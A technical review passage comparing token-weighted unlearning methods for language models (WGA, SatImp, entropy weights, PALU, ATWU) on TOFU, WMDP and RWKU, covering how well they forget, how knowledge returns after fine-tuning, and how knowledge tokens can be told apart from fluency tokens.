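With their settings of $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the weight is largest at a probability of 0.83 and is zero at 0 and 1. The table gives extraction strength for Llama 2 7B, first for the retain set and then for the forget set. Before unlearning, both were about 0.85.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.21 / 0.00 | 0.21 / 0.00 |
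| NPO | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.58 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.10 |
| WGA | 0.76 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.00 |
| SatImp | 0.80 / 0.06 | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.01 |

SatImp preserves a little more than WGA and forgets very slightly less, but this may be due to its larger exponent on $p$ rather than its importance factor. Yang and colleagues ran WGA with an exponent of 2, while SatImp's is 5, and their experiments show that larger exponents improve retention and weaken forgetting.

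SatImp without a retain term lowered the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP to 24.7% in biology and 24.6% in cybersecurity, about what guessing gives. But its accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 58.5% to 32.0%.

Yang and colleagues also compared soft weights with hard selection of the most likely, the least likely or random tokens in each answer. Hard selection usually improved on equal weights but did less well than soft weights. Wu and Zhou found that hard selection did better than soft weights with TokenUnlearn. The results may differ because a hard cut-off needs a good score, and a token's probability is a poor guide to whether it carries a fact.

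### Entropy weights

Koh and colleagues weight tokens by the entropy of the model's prediction. Their reasoning is that a structural word like "the" has few rivals, while a name or an occupation could have been many others. For an answer of $n$ tokens, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW) sets

$$w_t = \frac{n H_t}{\sum_j H_j} ,$$

so the weights always average 1. The forget loss is gradient ascent.

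To check whether the weights find the right tokens, they used Yang and colleagues' hand-made TOFU labels to compute the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen important token gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen unimportant one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy scored at least 0.06 higher than any other rule. The weight $1-p$ scored 0.66, and SatImp scored no higher. WGA and TNPO scored at or below 0.5, which is further evidence that confidence weights slow unlearning rather than select the important tokens.

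Weighting by entropy works badly on the Lindqvist sentence, though. With the entropies assumed earlier (1.5, 2.5, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 0.8), "born" gets the largest weight, and the facts' share of the push falls from 13% to 6%. The likely explanation is that a model fine-tuned on TOFU has memorised the answers' wording as well as the facts. Koh and colleagues found many structural tokens with probabilities close to 1. Suppose the model has memorised the Lindqvist sentence this way and gives the four fluency tokens probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97, with entropies of 0.07, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.16. The table shows the facts' share of the push in both cases.

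| Weight | Facts known, wording not memorised | Wording memorised too |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13% | 78% |
| p | 23% | 76% |
| p⁵ (WGA) | 59% | 67% |
| p⁵(1 − p) (SatImp) | 40% | 92% |
| Entropy (ETW) | 6% | 95% |

If the model has memorised the wording, the forget loss initially acts mostly on the facts, even when all tokens are weighted equally. Confidence weights shift some of this effect away from the facts, while entropy weights concentrate it on them further. If the model knows the facts but not the wording, entropy weights mostly favour places where a sentence could continue in many ways. WMDP's long technical texts are probably closer to this second case, so a method that finds the right tokens in TOFU may not find them in WMDP.

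Koh and colleagues tested three models on forgetting 20 authors. They counted a forget quality above 0.05 as a success. Each cell gives forget quality, then the percentage of model utility lost.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 / 4.3 | <0.001 / 4.4 | <0.001 / 1.3 |
| Noun mask | 0.002 / 3.5 | <0.001 / 5.0 | <0.001 / 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.094 / 6.6 | 0.078 / 4.3 | 0.468 / 6.3 |
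| WGA | 0.005 / 5.4 | <0.001 / 2.6 | <0.001 / 1.7 |
| SatImp | 0.001 / 5.3 | <0.001 / 3.2 | <0.001 / 2.5 |
| ETW | 0.322 / 3.5 | 0.468 / 3.7 | 0.010 / 1.8 |

ETW is clearly best on the two smaller models. On the largest, only NPO passes the test, but it reduces utility more. After ETW, the smallest model gave the key words an average probability of 0.415, the same as the model never trained on the forget set. The method is sensitive to the temperature used to compute the entropy, and the best value depends on how many authors the model has to forget.

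For WMDP, Koh and colleagues chose runs with MMLU scores close to 35%, which makes the comparison fairer. Zephyr 3B started at 53.0% on the biology questions and scored 36.5% after ETW, 37.3% after NPO and 39.8% after gradient ascent. The entity mask also reached 36.5% and did about a point better than ETW on cybersecurity. All of these runs lowered the model's MMLU score by about ten points.

### Forgetting only the start of a fact

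*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies the forget loss only to the first three tokens of each sensitive span, because the first tokens of a name or phrase often determine the rest. Its method, PALU, takes the spans from DistilBERT or GPT-4, as Zhou and colleagues do. The later tokens of a span get no loss at all, and a further term keeps the predictions of all the common tokens close to the original model's.

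PALU's forget loss differs from gradient ascent in giving the model something to predict instead. At each chosen position, it takes the $K = 5{,}000$ tokens that the original model considered most likely and pulls their logits towards a common value $c$:

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top }K}(z_v - c)^2 .$$

This flattens the prediction, so the probability taken from "Oslo" doesn't simply move to the next most likely token. When Zhai and colleagues set $K = 1$, so that only the most likely token's logit changed, model utility fell to almost zero. They got the best balance by setting $c$ to the average of all the current model's logits.

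After forgetting ten authors, Llama 2 7B had a forget quality of 0.71 and a model utility of 0.624, almost the same utility as a model never trained on those authors (0.627). TPO reached a forget quality of 0.63 and a utility of 0.586. On Llama 3.1 8B, PALU scored 0.92 and 0.616, and TPO scored 0.72 and 0.592.

Applying the loss to whole spans gave a forget quality of 0.63 and a utility of 0.609, so by these measures the loss didn't need to include the later tokens. Applying it to only the first quarter of each span wasn't enough, and gave a forget quality of 0.14. But the benchmark mostly tests whether the model starts the answer. A user who supplies the first few tokens of a name might still get the rest, because the loss wasn't applied directly to the later tokens.

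PALU also makes some texts less likely than they would be under a model never trained on them. Zhai and colleagues tested how well a model's loss separates forgotten texts from texts it has never seen. On Llama 3.1, the AUC was 0.36 for the model never trained on the forget set and 0.14 after PALU, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The unusually low likelihood of the forgotten texts could reveal what a developer had tried to remove.

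### Why the results do not add up to a ranking

Comparing the figures above across papers would be misleading because their set-ups differ. For example, three groups used NPO to make Llama 2 7B forget 20 TOFU authors, but they used different retain terms and tuned their settings differently. For extraction strength on the retain set, Yang and colleagues report 0.64, Wu and Zhou 0.47, and Wang and colleagues 0.13. These differences are larger than most of the gains that any paper reports for selecting tokens.

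The ranking of two methods can also change from one study to another. In their own tests on Llama 2 without a retain loss, Zhou and colleagues found equal forget quality for TPO and NPO, but a utility of 0.67 for TPO and only 0.11 for NPO. When Zhai and colleagues ran both methods on the same model and number of authors, forget quality was again equal, and utility was 0.586 for TPO and 0.592 for NPO.

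## Learning the token weights during unlearning

Restricting the forget loss to certain tokens is meant to preserve the model's performance on the retain set. The selectors described so far choose those tokens by indirect signs, such as a token's probability, its part of speech or a label from another language model. Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), by Yüce and colleagues, instead uses the harm to performance on the retain set as its criterion. It learns the token weights while the model unlearns, without labels or a second model.

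### Retain conflict

Making "Oslo" unlikely after "Vera Lindqvist was born in" should cost the retain set little, because no retained text depends on where she was born. Making "born" unlikely after "Vera Lindqvist was" may cost more, because the model predicts "born" in much the same way for other people. Retain conflict measures this cost. Let $R(\theta)$ be the total loss on the retain set for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $R^*$ its lowest possible value. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest value that the forget loss can take. For a set $A$ of tokens from the forget set,

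$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta\left[R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i\in A}\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_{\min}\big)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the sum of the damage to the retain set and the amount of forgetting still left to do. The minimum is the smallest sum that any compromise between the two can achieve. Adding a token to $A$ can never lower this minimum.

Yüce and colleagues assume that the forget set splits into knowledge tokens $F$ and fluency tokens $S$ such that, for some $\varepsilon \ge 0$ and $\delta > 0$,

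$$\kappa(F)\le\varepsilon, \qquad \kappa(\{i\})\ge\varepsilon+\delta \ \text{ for every } i\in S .$$

One model can forget all the knowledge tokens at the same time with a penalty of at most $\varepsilon$, but forgetting even one fluency token carries a penalty clearly larger than $\varepsilon$.

Computing the conflict of every token would require training a separate model for each one. The recovery theorem offers a way around this. Suppose training chooses both the model and a fixed number $k$ of tokens to forget, where $k$ is no larger than the number of knowledge tokens. For any choice $A$ of $k$ tokens, the lowest total loss it can reach is

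$$R^* + k\,\ell_{\min} + \kappa(A).$$

The first two terms are the same for every choice, so the best choice is the one with the lowest retain conflict. Any $k$ knowledge tokens have a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$, and any choice that includes a fluency token has a conflict of at least $\varepsilon+\delta$. The best choice therefore contains only knowledge tokens, and it contains all of them if $k$ equals the number of knowledge tokens. The Lindqvist sentence has 15 possible pairs of tokens, and "Oslo" and "1958" are the only pair without a fluency token.

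The fixed budget is essential because the forget loss is never positive, so without a budget, training could lower the total loss by selecting every token. If the budget is too large, training has to select fluency tokens. The argument also holds only if the forget loss has a minimum, and the loss in plain gradient ascent has none.

A serious objection to the separation assumption is that a large network could in principle learn an exception, making "born" unlikely after "Vera Lindqvist was" without changing its predictions for other sentences. If the retain set never mentions her, this exception would barely raise the retain loss, so "born" would have a retain conflict near zero, just like "Oslo". But real training takes a limited number of steps from an existing model, and in those steps its predictions about different people probably do change together. Retain conflict may therefore describe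 real training better than it describes the exact minimum in the theorem. Yüce and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may hold only approximately in natural language.

### The algorithm

ATWU gives each token a weight between 0 and 1, using a linear scorer:

$$g_t = \sigma(w\cdot h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, the vector that represents the token inside the model, $w$ is a learned vector of the same length, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Since $w$ starts at zero, every token starts with a weight of 0.5. The full objective is

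$$\alpha R(\theta) + \gamma\sum_t g_t\,p_t^{\beta g_t}\log p_t + \lambda_H\sum_t H(g_t) + \lambda_\rho\,(\bar g-\rho)^2 .$$

The second term is the saturated forget loss with the token weight also in the exponent. The entropy penalty $H(g) = -g\log g-(1-g)\log(1-g)$ is largest at $g = 0.5$, so it pushes weights towards 0 or 1. The budget penalty keeps the average weight $\bar g$ close to a chosen share $\rho$. Yüce and colleagues prove that strong enough penalties make the weights exactly 0 or 1 and meet the budget. However, the proof covers only freely chosen weights and a forget loss without the weight in the exponent.

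On TOFU, they set $\beta$ to 7. If the training code differentiated through the whole formula, a fully selected token would settle at a probability of $e^{-1/7}$, or about 0.87, so the model would barely forget it. The trained models forgot much more than that, so the code presumably treats the power of $p_t$ as a constant when computing gradients.

Training alternates between taking five steps on the model with the token weights fixed and updating the scorer with the model frozen. The retain loss doesn't depend on $w$, so the retain set affects the scorer only indirectly, through the updates already made to the model. The retain loss helps keep "born" likely while "Oslo" becomes unlikely, and the scorer can learn from this difference.

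An experiment by Yüce and colleagues supports this account. A scorer trained on a frozen model that had memorised the forget set failed to find the facts, because the model predicted almost every token nearly perfectly. A scorer trained the same way on a frozen model that had never seen the forget set did find them. ATWU therefore resembles a comparison with a reference model, except that the model being trained gradually becomes the reference.

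### Comparing token scores with labels

Yüce and colleagues tested whether the scores pick out the right tokens by comparing them with the TOFU labels of Zhou and colleagues. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a knowledge token scores higher than a non-knowledge token from the same answer, with ties counting as half. Random scores would average 50 on their scale.

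The Lindqvist sentence has two knowledge tokens and four fluency tokens, which makes eight pairs. If the score is the token's probability, "Oslo" (0.90) and "1958" (0.85) each score higher than three of the four fluency tokens, so the area is 75. But if the model has also memorised the wording and gives every fluency token a probability of at least 0.97, neither knowledge token scores higher than any fluency token, so the area is 0.

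| Token score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Saturation (WGA) | 33 |
| Assistant models, log-probability threshold | 54 to 63 |
| Importance (SatImp), entropy (ETW), noun mask (FUNDIAL) | 67 to 68 |
| ATWU | 75 |

Memorised wording probably explains why saturation does worse than chance. Koh and colleagues' entropy weights and Yang and colleagues' SatImp weights do clearly better, but no better than marking the nouns.

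ATWU still ranks about one pair in four wrongly, probably because it learns from an indirect signal. The linear scorer doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since it separated most of the tokens correctly after about a fifth of one pass over the data when trained directly on the labels.

### Surface measures and judged answers

Yüce and colleagues tested forgetting by asking each question in several paraphrases, both alone and after a few examples from the retain set. They used GPT-5.4 mini to compare the answers with the correct one, and scored each question by the answer that leaked the most. For the retain set, they averaged the scores over the paraphrases. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments matched human labels on about 96% of the 440 answers checked.

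They then computed three percentages. Forgetting is the percentage drop in the forget-set score from the original model, and retain damage is the same drop for the retain set. Net unlearning quality is forgetting minus retain damage, or zero if that is negative. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, ATWU lowered the forget-set score from 93.1 to 14.5 and the retain-set score from 43.0 to 40.3, which gives 84.4% forgetting, 6.3% retain damage and a net unlearning quality of 78.1%.

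The table compares token-weighted methods on this model after forgetting 20 TOFU authors. The first column of numbers is extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set, so higher is better.

| Method | Extraction gap | Forgetting | Retain damage | Net quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Unlearning, language-model assistants | 0.514 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 35.4 |
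| SEUL | 0.574 | 42.6 | 6.9 | 35.6 |
| ETW | 0.572 | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| Selective Unlearning, n-gram assistants | 0.559 | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| WGA | 0.696 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | 0.717 | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

FUNDIAL nearly ties with ATWU on extraction strength, but its net quality is less than half of ATWU's. Extraction strength depends on how much of the correct answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If a model answers "Vera Lindqvist was born in Oslo in 1957" and the year is wrong, its extraction strength is zero because it never reproduces the exact ending, even though it has revealed the city. The measure also misses correct answers that are worded differently.

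This weakens some of the evidence for earlier methods, since the main comparisons for TokenUnlearn, WGA and SatImp relied heavily on extraction strength. Yüce and colleagues also used the extraction gap to tune every method on TOFU, because one full evaluation cost about $180 in judge fees. Tuning on judged answers might have helped some of the other methods more than ATWU.

Judged evaluation can also miss problems, because a judge that only looks for the forgotten answer counts gibberish as successful forgetting. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate answers to forgotten questions on fluency, relevance, invented content and whether they avoided the truth. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, WGA scored 8.2 out of 10 on a combination of statistical measures but 0.4 on the judged ones, and SatImp scored 7.9 and 0.6. The judged scores may exaggerate the problem,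 because the relevance rating rewards refusals, which neither method teaches, and the ratings are combined with a harmonic mean, so one poor rating pulls down the whole score. But the paper's examples from both methods on other models do include strings of broken words and symbols.

### The right tokens with the wrong loss

Yüce and colleagues combined different token scores with different forget losses on the 1-billion-parameter model to separate the effect of the scores from that of the losses. The table gives net quality.

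| Tokens | Gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All, without token scores | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| True labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |
| ATWU scores | 27.2 | 58.5 |

Gradient ascent with true labels does slightly worse than the saturated loss without labels, so finding the right tokens doesn't make up for a bad loss. The labels add 15 points with gradient ascent and 45 with the saturated loss, so accurate selection is much more valuable with a better loss.

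The tuned forget weight $\gamma$ was 0.12 for gradient ascent on all tokens and 1.16 for WGA, with nearly the same retain weight for both. Gradient ascent has no stopping point, so it seems to need a small forget weight to avoid wrecking the model, which would explain why it leaves many facts in place.

ATWU's result of 78.1 also depends on putting the token weight in the exponent. With the ordinary saturated loss, ATWU reached 58.5, slightly below SatImp's 60.7, even though its token scores matched the labels better. The formula suggests that the change strengthens the update for tokens with uncertain weights, although Yüce and colleagues say it softens it. With $\beta = 7$, a token weight of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5, the factor that scales the update rises from $0.5^7$ to $0.5^{3.5}$, an 11-fold increase. The results are also consistent with a stronger update, as forgetting rose from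 61.9% to 84.4% and retain damage from 3.4% to 6.3%.

Further experiments, run with an earlier version of the code, tested changes to how the scorer is trained. Updating the scorer every five model steps gave a net quality of 66.6, while updating it after every step gave 31.1. A scorer trained beforehand on the original model and then frozen reached only 26.1, but freezing the finished scorer from one unlearning run and using it to unlearn a fresh copy of the model raised net quality to 71.6. The scorer therefore has to learn from a model that is forgetting, but it doesn't have to keep changing afterwards. Removing the budget penalty lowered net quality to 50 or less, while removing the entropy penalty lowered it by about one point.

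### Larger runs and better-tuned rivals

For their main results, Yüce and colleagues made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 forget 20 TOFU authors. They also made the smaller Phi-3-Mini forget ten real public figures from RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge that models acquire in pretraining. The RWKU forget set consists of paragraphs about these people, but the test consists of questions. Each table cell shows forgetting, retain damage and net quality.

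| Method | TOFU | RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 39.7 / 17.3 / 22.4 | 81.9 / 36.7 / 45.2 |
| NPO | 48.0 / 5.0 / 43.0 | 47.6 / 39.1 / 8.5 |
| WGA | 66.8 / 4.8 / 62.1 | 78.0 / 26.1 / 51.9 |
| SatImp | 78.6 / 3.0 / 75.6 | 77.3 / 29.3 / 48.0 |
| RMU | 87.2 / 1.3 / 85.9 | |
| JensUn | 98.0 / 9.6 / 88.3 | 85.4 / 36.1 / 49.3 |
| ATWU | 95.2 / 3.5 / 91.7 | 81.4 / 22.7 / 58.7 |

ATWU has the highest net quality on both TOFU and RWKU. JensUn, the method proposed in *Unlearning That Lasts*, comes close on TOFU, but the model trained with it wrote so repetitively that its win rate against the original model on ordinary requests was only 11%. On RWKU, which tests forgetting of real people, even ATWU lost more than a fifth of the retain score, so its near-perfect TOFU result is weak evidence of how cleanly a model can forget knowledge from pretraining. Adding ATWU's token weights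 to three other forget losses on RWKU improved net quality by 6 to 16 points.

RMU's result is perhaps the most surprising, because RMU disrupts internal activations and selects no tokens. Wang and colleagues had found it weaker than several other methods on TOFU. After Yüce and colleagues tuned its learning rate, its loss weights, the layer it acts on and the strength of the disruption, it beat most of the newer methods. Some reported progress may therefore come from comparing carefully tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

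RMU's ranking is not settled, though. *BLADE* (2026) used a judge model to compare eight methods for making a 3-billion-parameter model forget two TOFU authors. RMU averaged 0.43 out of 1 over five runs and came sixth, behind NPO (0.64) and even plain gradient ascent (0.59).

Small forget sets are a problem for ATWU as well, since they give the scorer few examples to learn from. With only two authors to forget, ATWU's net quality was 29.5 on the 1-billion-parameter model and 50.0 on the larger one, while a version of DPO adapted to unlearning reached 72.2 and 70.6. The final ATWU results come from single runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. A developer also has to guess the budget $\rho$, because the true share of knowledge tokens in a forget set is unknown.

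### Whether the knowledge returns after further training

Yüce and colleagues tested their models with new prompts but did not train them further. Fine-tuning is a harder test, and it matters for models with public weights because anyone can fine-tune them. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang and colleagues trained unlearned models for one more pass over the Harry Potter books they had been made to forget. The table shows scores for repeating the text and for answering questions about it, before and after this pass. The original model scored 99.6 for repeating the text and 58.3 for answering questions.

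| Method | Repeating text, before | After | Questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.0 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 43.0 |
| NPO | 10.4 | 68.6 | 12.9 | 46.1 |
| WGA | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| SatImp | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 31.5 |

Models unlearned with the two token-weighted methods recovered less than the others, but scores that had been zero still rose. Some of the rise may be new learning, since even a model never trained on the books would learn something from them.

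In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text from TOFU, including a control model that had never learned the forget set. Extraction strength rose from 0.11 to 0.74 after RMU and from 0.13 to 0.33 after NPO, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 in the control. RMU may therefore score well right after unlearning because it hides knowledge rather than erasing it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also reports a sharp rebound after RMU and the least recovery after NPO. On the Harry Potter books, however, models unlearned with NPO recovered the most text, so the ranking seems to depend on the benchmark.

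Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offer an explanation for why unlearning is easy to reverse. They compared unlearning updates with those made by an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the forgotten material. Within the part of the model's internal representations that they analysed, both put about a third or more of their change into the same 50 directions, which also carry much of the information in ordinary text. Unlearning that changes those directions damages general abilities and is easy to reverse. Their method mostly avoids changing them. After further training, its reduction in the probability of forgotten answers, relative to the original model, was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best of five older methods. The five included RMU and UNDIAL, the method that FUNDIAL restricts to nouns. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also attributes the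 fragility to changes in the dominant directions.

If this is right, choosing tokens well is not enough to make forgetting last. A forget loss applied only to "Oslo" still changes the internal directions the model uses to predict it, and the model may use many of those directions for ordinary text too. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested ATWU or hard token selection.

Unlearned knowledge can return after fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found this in most of its unlearned models after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found the same effect and attributed it to syntax. That would be a problem for token selection, which deliberately leaves sentence patterns intact. Fine-tuning on other sentences containing "was born in" might then help the model recover "Oslo".

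## How far knowledge and fluency can be separated token by token

Token selection only makes sense if some tokens carry knowledge and others merely keep the text fluent. Researchers have defined knowledge tokens in at least six ways, which give different results even for simple sentences. The Lindqvist sentence makes the distinction look easier than it is, because its facts are a place and a year.

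### Six definitions applied to one answer

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget where Vera Lindqvist was born. The forget set contains the question "Where was Vera Lindqvist born?" and the answer "The writer Vera Lindqvist was born in Oslo". The model has learned that she is a writer and that she was born in Oslo, but it has not memorised the wording. The table shows which words each definition would probably select.

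| A knowledge token is one that... | writer | Vera | born | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is a noun or name (part of speech) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| the model finds hard to predict (surprise) | Yes | No | No | No |
| is harder to predict with the question's nouns hidden (cue dependence) | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly |
| only a model trained on the fact predicts well (informed against uninformed) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
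| the model can stop predicting at little cost to the retain set (retain conflict) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| people say answers the question (human judgement) | No | No | No | Yes |

All five automatic definitions select "writer", which states a fact about Lindqvist but not the one the developer wants to remove. If the request were to forget everything about her, "writer" should be selected and the human label would be wrong. Even the comparison of models depends on the rest of the data. In TOFU, all the invented people are authors, so a model that had never been trained on text about one of them would still predict "author".

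Surprise misses "Oslo" because the model already knows it. Cue dependence nearly misses it because the answer repeats her name first.

Koh and colleagues show similar disagreements on real TOFU answers. One question asks which genre the invented author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote in, and the answer is "Love Inspired". The noun and entity masks also marked words repeated from the question, such as "author" and her name. Of the seven rules compared, only the entropy weights singled out "Love Inspired". Yang and colleagues marked the same two words by hand, since they count only the core of each answer as important.

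Ujváry, Béthune and colleagues (2026), in *LaCy*, raise a different problem with surprise as a measure. They pretrain small models that can pass a difficult token to a larger model, so they must decide which tokens the small model should learn. The small model's loss is high on "Salzburg" after "Mozart was born in", but it can also be high on "cat" after "The", where "time" would have been just as good. They therefore call a prediction acceptable if it keeps the statement consistent with the original text and close to it in meaning. For example, "metro" can replace "Yellow" in a text that says a Lisbon station is part of the Yellow line, but "linguist" can't replace "mathematician" in a sentence about Alan Turing.

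Ujváry and colleagues had a frontier model judge a 1.3-billion-parameter model's predictions at about 44,000 positions in Wikipedia articles. The judge accepted predictions less often where the loss was high, and also where a grammar parser had marked the true token as factual. Neither signal was enough alone. For example, the parser would mark "Party" after "politician for the Moderate", which even a small model can predict. Their method, LaCy, passes on only the tokens that the parser marks and that also have a high loss. It produced more accurate biographies than using the parser alone or an adapted version of Rho-1.

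Their parser rules also count only the first mention of a name as a fact, because the model can copy later mentions from the text.

### Hard cases

A single function word can reverse a fact, as "not" does in "Vera Lindqvist did not win the prize". A noun mask skips it, and so would a rule that treats all function words as general, which Zhou and colleagues suggest as a simple way to preserve utility. Comparing an informed model with an uninformed one does pick out "not", but gives it a low score. Suppose the informed model gives "not" a probability of 0.95 and the uninformed one gives it 0.50. The difference in loss is 0.64, compared with 3.81 for "Oslo" if its probabilities are 0.90 and 0.02. When the uninformed model is evenly split between two options, this difference can never exceed 0.69, however important the fact is. A method that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens will therefore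 tend to select names and dates over "not". Selective Unlearning subtracts the probabilities instead, which brings the scores closer together, at 0.45 for "not" and 0.88 for "Oslo".

The same limit applies to a pronoun that reveals someone's sex, such as "she" in a text about a person called Kim. If the person is called Vera, both models expect "she" from the first name alone, so the score is close to zero even though the pronoun still gives the information away. A developer who wants to hide the person's sex has to deal with the pronoun, but one who only wants to remove a birthplace can ignore it.

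The word "virus" is used in both medicine and computing, and a list of words can't determine how to treat it because it belongs in the forget set of one project and the retain set of another. The surrounding text usually shows which sense is meant, but sometimes only after the word has appeared. In "The virus spread to four hundred laptops", a model reading from left to right must predict the first words before the subject is clear. A classifier can label "virus" correctly here if it reads the whole passage, but not reliably from the preceding text alone.

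For a developer who wants to remove knowledge of procedures, "insert" is a knowledge token in "insert the catheter", although it is a fluency token in most other sentences. Knowing the procedure includes knowing that this step comes after cleaning the skin and before securing the tube. A noun mask removes the names of the equipment but leaves the order of the steps. Comparing models could identify the verb if only the informed model expects it at that point. Retain conflict might also be low for this token, since the model can still predict "insert" in other contexts, such as inserting a key or a coin.

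**The pieces of a name.** In another TOFU example from Koh and colleagues, a character's parents are a waiter and an optometrist. The entropy weights highlight "Wait" and "Opt", the first pieces of the two occupations. The probability of a word is the product of its pieces' probabilities, so its loss is a sum:

$$-\log p(\text{Optometrist}) = -\log p(\text{Opt}) - \log p(\text{ometrist}\mid\text{Opt}) .$$

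If "Opt" has a probability of 0.02 and the rest of the word has a probability of 0.95 given "Opt", the first piece accounts for 3.91 of the total loss of 3.96. But LaCy gives every piece the label of the whole word. This makes sense if the model should hand over complete words, but it also marks later pieces that any model could predict.

A model can sometimes infer a fact that no sentence in its training data states. Suppose one sentence says that Lindqvist was 32 when her first novel appeared, and another says that it appeared in 1990. Together they imply that she was born in 1957 or 1958. A developer could train the model to forget "1958" everywhere it occurs, and the model could still work this out. Forgetting "32" or "1990" would prevent the inference, but each looks harmless alone and may belong in the retain set. Per-token weights cannot mark only the combination as sensitive. If the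 retain set includes both sentences and the model can subtract, the request to forget her birth year conflicts with the request to retain them.

### Why entropy is ambiguous

High entropy doesn't show whether more than one continuation would be right. Suppose a model divides its prediction evenly among ten words in each of three places. In the first, the words are adjectives that would all suit the sentence. In the second, they are connectives such as "but" and "because", and in the third, they are towns where Lindqvist might have been born. The entropy is 2.30 nats each time. Only the towns have a single correct answer, and the model hasn't learned it, so there is nothing to unlearn. Studies of reasoning have found that a connective may determine where an argument goes next, though it doesn't state any fact.

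A fact that the model has memorised well, on the other hand, must have low entropy. If the correct token has probability $p$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, Koh and colleagues note that the highest possible entropy is

$$H_{\max}(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{V-1} ,$$

which occurs when the remaining probability is spread evenly over all other tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token with a probability of 0.5 can have an entropy anywhere from 0.69 to 6.57. At a probability of 0.99, the maximum is 0.17. Koh and colleagues present the wide range as an advantage of entropy over confidence, and for uncertain tokens it is. But the range nearly disappears for the facts a model knows best.

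Entropy can still rank well-memorised facts first if the model has memorised the wording even more firmly, as it probably has on TOFU. Wu and Zhou rely on hiding nouns rather than on entropy to find these facts.

### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can measure which predictions fine-tuning changes without defining knowledge in advance. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues did this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) for models tuned to act as assistants. The tuned model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and recorded where the tuned model's token ranked in the base model's prediction.

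The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the two models agreed on the breed's name, weight and length. The tokens that the base model ranked below third were often words like "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Lin, Ravichander and colleagues conclude that this kind of tuning mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

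This is good evidence about where the facts came from, but weaker evidence that the other words are only style. The base model could read everything the tuned model had written so far, so an opening such as "Thank you for asking!" had already steered it towards answering. The word "cannot" carries no knowledge of the subject, but it may determine whether the model refuses a dangerous request, so it isn't there just for fluency. Training aimed at behaviour needs a third category for such words.

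*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, makes a similar comparison for reinforcement learning on mathematics, measuring how much the whole prediction changes at each position. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the change was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. Supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at far more positions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had counted few shifted positions even in models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but they sorted positions by token rank, and a prediction can change a lot without changing which token ranks first.

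The gains from training depended on the few positions where it changed the model's predictions. When the Qwen team let the base model write and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, the swaps recovered those gains. Replacing a similarly small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices erased them. Most numbers and operators were at unchanged positions. "The" was among the most common words at changed positions, yet most occurrences of "the" had hardly changed. A word's identity is therefore a poor guide to whether training changed its prediction. Entropy was also unreliable, since one of the training methods changed confident predictions as well as uncertain ones.

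### Shuffling the answers

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, try to separate the two kinds of token by breaking the link between requests and answers. Their data shows a model choosing software tools for a user. They take 1% of the examples, shuffle the answers so that each request has somebody else's answer, and fine-tune a copy of the model on the result. The copy can learn the format and stock phrases such as "By doing so", which fit any request, but not which tool suits which request. The score of a token in the original data is

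$$\text{LD}_t = \ell_t^{\text{shuffled}} - \ell_t^{\text{original}} ,$$

where the first loss comes from the copy and the second from the model before fine-tuning. If the loss has fallen or stayed the same, the token counts as boilerplate. If it has risen, it counts as reasoning. The main fine-tuning run then gives more weight to whichever group currently has the higher loss.

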